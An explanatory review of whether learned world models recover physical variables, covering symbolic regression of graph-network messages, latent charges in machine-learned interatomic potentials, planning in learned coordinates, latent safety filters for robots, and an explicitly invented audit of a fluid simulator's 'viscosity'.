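The sparsity penalty failed completely for charges, and the failure did not show in the prediction error. On three-dimensional charges, the network with the penalty predicted accelerations more accurately than the other two networks, although its main message components were unrelated to the force.

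### From a message to a formula

Symbolic regression, the formula search used on the orbit transformers, can then be applied to the message function alone, which makes the search much easier. If the message function and the update function each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means going through two billion candidates instead of a billion times a billion combinations.

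For the two-dimensional springs, the search described one message component as approximately

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis and r is the total distance. The true force is proportional to (Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r), so the component is a mixture of the two force components, as the derivation predicts.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned the method into a software package. It records the inputs and outputs of any part of a trained network and searches for a formula that relates them. The formula can then replace that part, and the rest of the network can continue training. They also added a new way to limit messages, which starts with 100 components and gradually switches off those that vary least. They say this works without knowing the number of dimensions in advance, but the schedule they describe ends at the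 correct number, and they do not explain how it would find that number for an unknown system.

They repeated the particle experiments with four forces in two dimensions and searched for formulas for two message components per force, which made eight cases. The two-component and pruned networks each gave the right form of the law in all eight, the network with the sparsity penalty in six, and the unrestricted network in four. The scoring was lenient, since a formula could pass even if it had a small extra constant or included only one of the two directions.

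For the gravity-like forces, the formulas contained the mass of the sending body but not that of the receiving body. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer explain that the message function can compute accelerations instead of forces, so the update function doesn't need to divide by mass. The predictions are the same either way, so A can depend on the receiving body, and here it equals one divided by that body's mass.

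A formula can also look unfamiliar because the network uses different coordinates. In another test, the researchers mixed the three variables of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, into ten observed numbers. Their network compressed these to three and learned how the three change. The resulting formulas differed from Lorenz's equations, partly because the network's variables were linear mixtures of the original ones. The formulas still reproduced the system's two-lobed shape and predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network they came from.

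### The masses of the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, the solar-system study by Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, applies the method to the real trajectories of 31 bodies, sampled every half hour. Each body has one trainable number, which is the same at every time step.

| Built in | Learned |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs and add up | How the force depends on displacement and on the two bodies' numbers |
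| Acceleration is the net force divided by the body's number (Newton's second law) | The numbers for 30 bodies |
| The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | The gravitational constant, in units based on the Sun's mass |

Imposing Newton's third law makes the number learned for each body behave like a mass. The Sun accelerates Jupiter about 1,047 times as strongly as Jupiter accelerates the Sun, so the two forces can be equal only if Jupiter's number is about 1/1,047 of the Sun's. Without the third law, the messages could be accelerations and the numbers could be almost anything.

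The overall scale of the masses is undetermined, as in the earlier discussion of GM, so the team set the Sun's mass to 1 and the network learned the other masses relative to it.

The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%, and refitting them with the discovered formula, Newton's law, reduced the error to 1.6%. As expected, the largest errors were for bodies with a weak pull on the others. The network's orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, while Newton's law with the refitted masses did as well over three years as it did with the correct masses.

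### Charges learned from energies and forces

Chemists simulate molecules and materials with interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The forces are the derivatives of this energy. Neural networks can learn such a potential from quantum-mechanical calculations, usually done with density functional theory (DFT). Most of these networks compute an energy for each atom from its neighbours within a few ångströms (1 Å is 0.1 nanometres) and add up these energies, so they can miss electrical forces between distant atoms.

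Latent Ewald summation adds a second small network, which outputs one number q for each atom based on its surroundings. The total energy is then

E = E_short + C Σ qᵢqⱼ s(rᵢⱼ)/rᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of atoms, C is Coulomb's constant and s is a smoothing factor that approaches 1 at long distances. For materials simulated as an endlessly repeating box, a standard technique called Ewald summation adds up the contributions of all the copies. Training fits only the energies and forces, without any labels for charge.

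Suppose two ions 10 Å apart attract each other with an energy of 1.44 eV. They are too far apart for the short-range part to account for this, so the energy must come from their latent charges. C is 14.4 eV Å when charges are in units of the proton's charge, e, so the product of the two latent charges must be −1. With three or more ions, the products for each pair determine every charge, up to a sign shared by all of them.

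Kim, King and colleagues (2024), in *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, first tested the method on a simulated gas of particles with known charges of +1 and −1. The learned charges were nearly exact after training on just ten configurations, once the team corrected the overall sign.

Real molecules have no such reference, because their electrons form a continuous cloud and different rules for dividing it among the atoms give different partial charges. But a molecule's dipole moment, which describes the separation of its positive and negative charge, can be measured. For small protein fragments outside the training set, dipole moments calculated from the latent charges matched DFT with an R² of 0.993. For quadrupole moments, which describe the charge distribution in more detail, R² was 0.954. The latent charges differed considerably from one conventional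 set of partial charges, although both sets gave accurate moments.

Born effective charges are also measurable. An atom's Born effective charge is the change in the material's polarization when the atom moves, divided by the distance it moves. It can differ from the atom's charge because moving an atom also redistributes charge. Suppose two atoms 1 Å apart have charges of +0.5 and −0.5, and the size of each charge grows by 0.3 for every ångström the atoms move apart. The dipole moment then increases at a rate of 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8, so the Born effective charge is 0.8.

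Zhong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning interatomic potential can infer electrical response*, calculated these charges for water and for lead titanate, a crystal with a permanent polarization. The charges for water agreed well with DFT. For lead titanate, the typical error in the main components was 0.59 e, which is substantial even compared with the ions' nominal charges of +2, +4 and −2. The model did correctly predict that many of the Born charges are larger than these nominal values. *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought* (2025) reports that the Born charges become accurate with even less training data than the forces do.

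Energies and forces alone do not determine the size of these charges. Electrons partly screen the interaction between ions, so the model learns smaller charges. Zhong and colleagues therefore used DFT to calculate ε∞, which measures this screening, and multiplied the latent charges by √ε∞. This factor is 1.35 for water and 2.7 for lead titanate.

### What energies and forces leave open

According to *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3* (2026), a potential problem is that nothing constrains the sign, size or total of the latent charges. In *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials* (November 2026), Ibrahim worked out what can be determined about these charges from energies and forces. Ibrahim compared a standard model with a constrained one that corrects the charges to add up to the known total.

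| What stays open | Reason | Result in the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sign | The energy depends only on products of charges | Opposite signs on one of two water data sets |
| Overall scale | The short-range energy can compensate at close range, and small simulation boxes contain few distant pairs | Charges differed by factors of 1.18 and 0.72 on the water data sets |
| Division among neighbouring atoms | The short-range energy can compensate | Correlation of only 0.61 between the models' charge patterns on salt clusters |
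| Total charge | Each atom's charge depends only on its surroundings | The standard model missed the total by 0.8 e and 1.8 e on two kinds of salt cluster |

The failure to recover the sign is structural for neutral systems, while the failure to recover the scale is practical, because data on well-separated ions would determine it. In water, the pattern of charges was well determined apart from its sign, with a correlation between the models of 1.00 on one data set and −0.98 on the other.

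The salt clusters show how a model can get the total charge wrong. One cluster has nine sodium and eight chlorine atoms, the other has one sodium atom fewer, and both have a total charge of +1. Removing the atom removes its latent charge of about 1, and the charges of the remaining atoms cannot change enough to compensate because most of their surroundings are the same. The standard model's totals were about +0.2 and −0.8. Its average force error was still only 14.2 meV/Å, compared with 13.2 for the constrained model and 37.2 for a model without charges. Kim and colleagues had found that the charges usually add up to nearly the right total without a constraint, so whether the total is right depends on the system and perhaps on the implementation.

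Correcting the total charge did not make the rest of the charge pattern physical. The constrained model's dipole moments for the clusters had a correlation of −0.98 with reference values, so they pointed the wrong way. The reference values came from one conventional set of partial charges, but using a different set would be unlikely to reverse the dipoles. The excellent dipole moments for protein fragments therefore do not guarantee good ones for other systems.

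Errors can also appear at distances that the training data do not cover. In simulations of liquid water, the constrained model gave individual molecules small fluctuating charges of about 0.04 e. Over long distances, such charges could cause the water to screen electric fields as a metal does. Ibrahim's analysis suggests that this model does not have this problem, but the simulation boxes in its training data were too small to ensure that.

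### Do these designs presuppose the physics?

One can object that a network with a place for mass will naturally produce something like mass. Lemos and colleagues partly agree, writing that their result was possible only because they built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their experiment does not show that a network would learn a concept of mass by itself.

The design did not contain Jupiter's mass or the inverse-square law. Cranmer and colleagues used the same architecture for several force laws, including one that switches off at short distances, and recovered different formulas, so the architecture cannot have determined the formula. Latent Ewald summation, by contrast, builds in Coulomb's law and learns the charges.

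Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known law, predicting the density around a clump of dark matter from the properties of nearby clumps. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they left the densest regions out of training, a formula of the same form had an error of 0.089 in those regions, compared with 0.142 for the network. The method can find a useful relationship that nobody built in. But without a known variable for comparison, it is unclear whether the message represents a physical quantity.

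A more serious problem is that a built-in assumption can be wrong. The salt-cluster model was built on the assumption that an atom's charge depends only on its surroundings, and it predicted forces well even though its total charge was wrong. Giving a variable its own place makes it easy to find, but researchers still need to compare it with independent measurements, such as known masses or dipole moments.

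These results also provide little evidence about networks without such a structure. The transformers trained on orbits had no separate place for the force between two bodies, and even in a graph network, force was not prominent when the messages had 100 unrestricted components. Both designs start from a list of bodies or atoms and their positions, which a model trained on video would first have to infer from pixels.

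## How far a recovered variable justifies trust in a world model

Even a variable that matches independent measurements justifies trust only if it matters for what someone wants to do with the model. This table compares five uses with the claims defined at the start (decodable, prominent, used, steerable and identifiable):

| Use | Evidence it requires | Claims that add little |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting in familiar conditions | Low error on new runs from those conditions | All five |
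| Forecasting in new conditions | Forecasts that change by the right amount when the variable changes | Decodable, prominent |
| Planning actions | Correct predicted effects of actions, and a hidden state from which the planner can compute its costs | Prominent |
| Learning new science | An identifiable variable that agrees with independent measurements | Steerable |
| Checking safety | A hidden state that separates safe situations from unsafe ones in the conditions of use | Prominent |

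For familiar conditions, requiring that a physical variable be recoverable can lead to a worse choice of model. The orbit transformers with long contexts forecast better than those with short contexts, although force was harder to read from them. The variable matters more in new conditions, since a network whose weights encode the viscosity of water will fail on honey. Probes are of limited help for new science because they need labeled values of the variable.

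### Planning in rotated coordinates

The clearest formal argument for recovery concerns planning. In the idealized world of the LeJEPA theorems, a perfectly trained encoder stores a rotation of the true state z. Theorem 4 of Klindt and colleagues says that a planner working in these rotated coordinates finds the same actions, at the same total cost, as one working with z. It assumes that the planner has the true dynamics, expressed in the rotated coordinates, and that the cost ℓ of taking action a in state z satisfies

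ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation R,

with the same condition for the cost of the final state. The proof is short. Any sequence of actions leads to the same states up to a rotation, and a rotation leaves every cost unchanged, so the cheapest sequence is the same.

Under this condition, the cost can depend on the state only through its distance from the origin, because a rotation can turn any state into any other state at the same distance. Even the squared distance to a fixed goal violates the condition. Klindt and colleagues solve this by rotating the goal along with the state, which happens automatically if the planner receives the goal as an observation and passes it through the same encoder.

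A cost that concerns only speed shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take the earlier network that stores s = (x + v)/√2 and d = (x − v)/√2 for a puck with position x and velocity v. The user wants the puck to end up slow, so the true cost is v², but the planner mistakes d for velocity:

| Plan | Final x | Final v | True cost, v² | s | d | Planner's cost, d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
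| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The planner chooses A, which leaves the puck moving. Using the cost (s − d)²/2 fixes this, because it equals v². A linear probe can supply the weights, but fitting it requires some labeled speeds. Klindt and colleagues say the theorem also covers quadratic costs written directly in the learned coordinates. Planning with such a cost is consistent, but the cost may not be the one the user intended. In the example, penalizing d² penalizes (x − v)²/2.

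One experiment tested the link between recovery and planning on the simulated two-joint arm. Straight lines in the hidden space connected 30 pairs of start and goal poses, and the nearest stored images were used to turn these lines back into arm movements. The movements were about as direct as straight lines in the true joint angles when the encoder was trained on Gaussian poses, but longer when it was trained on a controller's movements. Across all encoders, the movements became more direct as the R² for the angles rose.

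This supports the theorem for the encoder, but a planner also needs a model of what its actions do, which the theorem takes as given. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, the predicted effect of a push still depended far too little on mass, even after mass was made easier to read. A planner using such a model would push heavy objects too gently, however good the model's coordinates were.

### Verifying safety in physical terms

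Formal verification tries to prove that a controller never brings a system into a forbidden state, such as a car leaving its lane. For a controller that relies on a camera, engineers can train a network to generate the image that belongs to each state, then analyze this network and the controller together. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, point out that if the generator's inputs have no physical meaning, the proof gives no guarantee about the physical world. It covers a range of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can say which real situations these correspond to. They propose four principles for avoiding this:

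| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Structure the hidden state by physical purpose | Separate parts for a car's own motion, its interactions with other cars, and the surroundings |
| Make the hidden state respond to changes in the input as the physics does | Shifting the image shifts the encoded position by the matching amount, while irrelevant changes leave it alone |
| Adapt training to the labels available | Use exact positions where they exist, and ranges or smoothness of motion where they do not |
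| Divide the generated image among several small decoders | Verify each decoder separately, then combine the results |

They tested the principles on two simple simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. The first three principles reduced errors in predicting the physical state, although structuring the hidden state helped mainly with predictions further ahead.

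Dividing the image made the decoders smaller but less accurate. On the cart task, decoder parameters fell from 200,259 to 144,665, but the image's mean squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. On the landing task, parameters fell from 360,773 to 78,101 and the error rose from 0.19 to 0.31. Both errors rose by more than 60%, even though the small decoders received the exact physical state and the baseline did not. Peper and colleagues still call the quality comparable. None of these tests verified a controller, so the main argument for the principles remains untested.

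The argument is still sound for proofs about physical states. But physically meaningful variables are not enough, because a proof about a model establishes little about the real system if the model's dynamics are wrong.

### Safety bounds without named variables

Some safety guarantees do not require named variables. A safety filter checks each action a planner proposes and switches to a backup controller if the action looks dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the filter's threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the danger scores of known hazards held out from training. With 99 such hazards and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the filter refuses every action scoring at least that high. If new hazards come from the same distribution, the chance of accepting one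 is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

This bound holds for any hidden state and any scoring method, even a poor one. But a poor hidden state makes the filter reject more safe actions, because the filter cannot distinguish situations that share a hidden state. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group similar hidden states and actions, then calculate the share of safe actions whose group also contains a hazard. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions are in such groups, a filter that makes one decision per group must reject at least 20% of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. In their simulated navigation task, an additional encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest share, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions.

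A safety filter therefore needs a hidden state that separates safe from unsafe situations, but it need not contain position or speed in recognizable form. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how world models can predict safe outcomes in unfamiliar situations, so the filter overestimates safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted hidden state with the one encoded from the next observation, then judging safety by the worst case within the range of recent errors.

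A filter can fail badly if the hidden state lacks a critical variable. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 with an added infrared camera. A probe for overheating was right 87% of the time on the ordinary images, but most frames were safe, so it could score well while missing many dangerous ones. When safe and unsafe frames counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 98% for the infrared images.

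In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A probe on the camera images detected spills with 99% accuracy once they had happened. But for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of spilling. A model that also received touch data, and could therefore detect the bottle's weight, underestimated the risk this badly only once. Reading the current state accurately therefore doesn't guarantee predicting a failure in time to prevent it.

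### Readable physics and wrong videos

Video generators show a similar gap. Probes can read speed and gravity from several of them, but Kneifl and colleagues cite benchmarks in which plausible-looking generated videos break physical laws. Esmati and colleagues cite tests in which larger video models still fail to extrapolate simple mechanics and instead imitate the closest training example.

These findings are compatible because the probes read simulated clips in which the motion was already correct. A network could also represent position, velocity and gravity accurately and still combine them wrongly when predicting the next frame. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes test for physical states, not the laws that connect them.

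Information in a generator's features can be useful even if the generator does not fully use it. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) reports that probes can predict from a generator's intermediate features whether people will rate a video as physically plausible. Using these predictions to guide generation made the videos more plausible without retraining the generator, which suggests that the generator does not fully use this information on its own.

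### Contacts, hidden objects and new scenes

An average probe score can hide failures at the moments that matter most. Suppose a velocity probe is perfect except during contact, when it does no better than guessing the mean. If contact takes up 5% of frames and velocity varies as much during contact as at other times, the overall R² is still 0.95. In the simulated collisions in Liu and Chen's *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026), contact lasted an average of 1.5 out of 30 frames, or about 5%.

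Liu and Chen trained three kinds of network to predict the motion of objects that move freely, collide or pass out of view. They then fitted a linear classifier whose scores for ordinary motion, contact and hidden objects always add up to 1. Around a collision, the contact score rose and the motion score fell. The hidden-object score similarly rose when an object disappeared. Because one score can't rise unless another falls, the drop in the motion score doesn't show that velocity becomes harder to read.

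They also removed the classifier's directions from the hidden states. Removing the contact direction increased prediction error during collisions in all nine trained networks, and the average increase was larger than from removing a random direction. For hidden objects, removing a random direction hurt predictions more than removing the hidden-object direction. The networks' forecasts therefore depend fairly specifically on the contact direction, but the evidence for a dedicated hidden-object direction is weak. An audit should repeat both the probe and the intervention separately for contacts and hidden objects.

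A readout's scale and offset can also drift when the scene changes, as they did for the probes of Kneifl and colleagues. Suppose a robot must stop when its speed exceeds 2 m/s, and in a new room the probe reads half the true speed plus 0.3. At 3 m/s it reads 1.8, so the robot keeps going, even though the reading correlates perfectly with speed. Good scores in the original scenes did not predict which readouts a few labeled clips could correct. Open-Sora had matched the other two generators in those scenes on most quantities at low noise, but it was the only one whose probes still transferred poorly after such a correction.

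### Asking what would happen if a variable changed

A learned simulator can answer what-if questions only if setting the recovered variable produces the right consequences. Brodjian and colleagues, whose two-disc model was discussed earlier, also trained networks on the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's tokens to the other colour. They changed a token's colour in the hidden state and scored the predicted legal moves from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the changed board).

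Under the standard rules, an edit based on a linear probe scored +0.82. In a version without flips, where each square always receives the same colour, the probe read the board perfectly, but the same kind of edit scored −0.95. The training games in this version never show what would follow if a token had the other colour. This problem could also arise with physical data. If every thick fluid in a data set also starts with large eddies, a probe may read viscosity well from a simulator that has never had to separate the effects of viscosity and initial eddy size.

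Brodjian and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a network needs only the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. Training does not reward it for representing distinctions that this summary leaves out, even if the network is larger or trains for longer. They tested the idea by showing each frame of a disc world from a different viewpoint. The network received the viewpoint only after computing its hidden state, so that state had to work for every viewpoint. On a version with eight-pixel frames, the score of the probe-based edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55. More varied prediction tasks can therefore make a hidden state easier to edit, though these tests covered only one step ahead.

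### Auditing a simulator said to have learned viscosity

Suppose that a developer says a fluid simulator has learned viscosity. The simulator and all its results here are invented. It receives several frames of an unstirred two-dimensional flow and forecasts the later ones. Viscosity ranges from 0.003 to 0.05, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and independent of the starting pattern. The R² values are for the logarithm of viscosity on held-out runs:

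| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Recovery reference | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained simulator | 0.70 |
| Linear probe on an untrained copy | 0.48 |
| Slope ratio for energy loss | 0.3 |

The reference of 0.95 shows that the frames contain enough information to estimate viscosity to within a typical factor of 1.2. The probe on the trained simulator is typically off by a factor of 1.6, so it might estimate a viscosity of 0.02 as 0.013 or 0.031. The probe on the untrained copy is typically off by a factor of 1.8, so training helped, but less than the R² values might suggest. The gain of 0.22 would also fall short of the 0.3 that Modgil required in advance for viscosity.

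The slope ratio compares the forecasts' dependence on viscosity with the true dependence. A forecaster that minimizes squared error should have a ratio below 1, because it moves its predictions towards the average when viscosity is uncertain. If energy loss is roughly linear in the logarithm of viscosity, the best forecaster's ratio is about equal to the R² with which it can infer viscosity, which would be 0.95 from the frames and 0.7 from the linear probe's output. A ratio of 0.3 means the forecasts respond less than half as strongly as the linearly readable information would allow. At that ratio, if doubling the viscosity raises the true energy loss from 10% to 20%, a forecast that is correct for the thinner fluid rises only to 13%.

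| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The data determine viscosity | Passes |
| Viscosity is decodable | Passes, but only roughly |
| Learning the real dynamics made it decodable | Not shown without a control trained on false physics |
| The forecasts use viscosity | Passes if the uncertainty in the slope ratio excludes zero |
| The forecasts use viscosity correctly | Fails |
| Viscosity is prominent or steerable | Not tested |
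| Training identifies viscosity | Not shown without a mathematical argument, which agreement between separately trained copies could support |

The simulator is suitable for forecasting flows like those in its training data if its errors on held-out runs are acceptable for the thinnest and thickest fluids as well as on average. It is not suitable for viscosities outside the training range, or for planning how much longer to stir a thicker fluid, because it would greatly underestimate the extra time needed. These results also don't support a safety case or a scientific claim based on the simulator's internal viscosity. A filter calibrated on labeled failures could still provide a safety bound in familiar conditions. For measuring viscosity alone, the supervised estimator behind the reference is a better choice because it is much more accurate than the probe.

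Since the hidden state contains more information about viscosity than the forecasts use, the developer should first try to improve the part that makes the forecasts, for example by retraining it on pairs of runs that start from the same flow but have different viscosities. If the slope ratio rises to about 0.7 and stops there, the next step is to improve the encoder.
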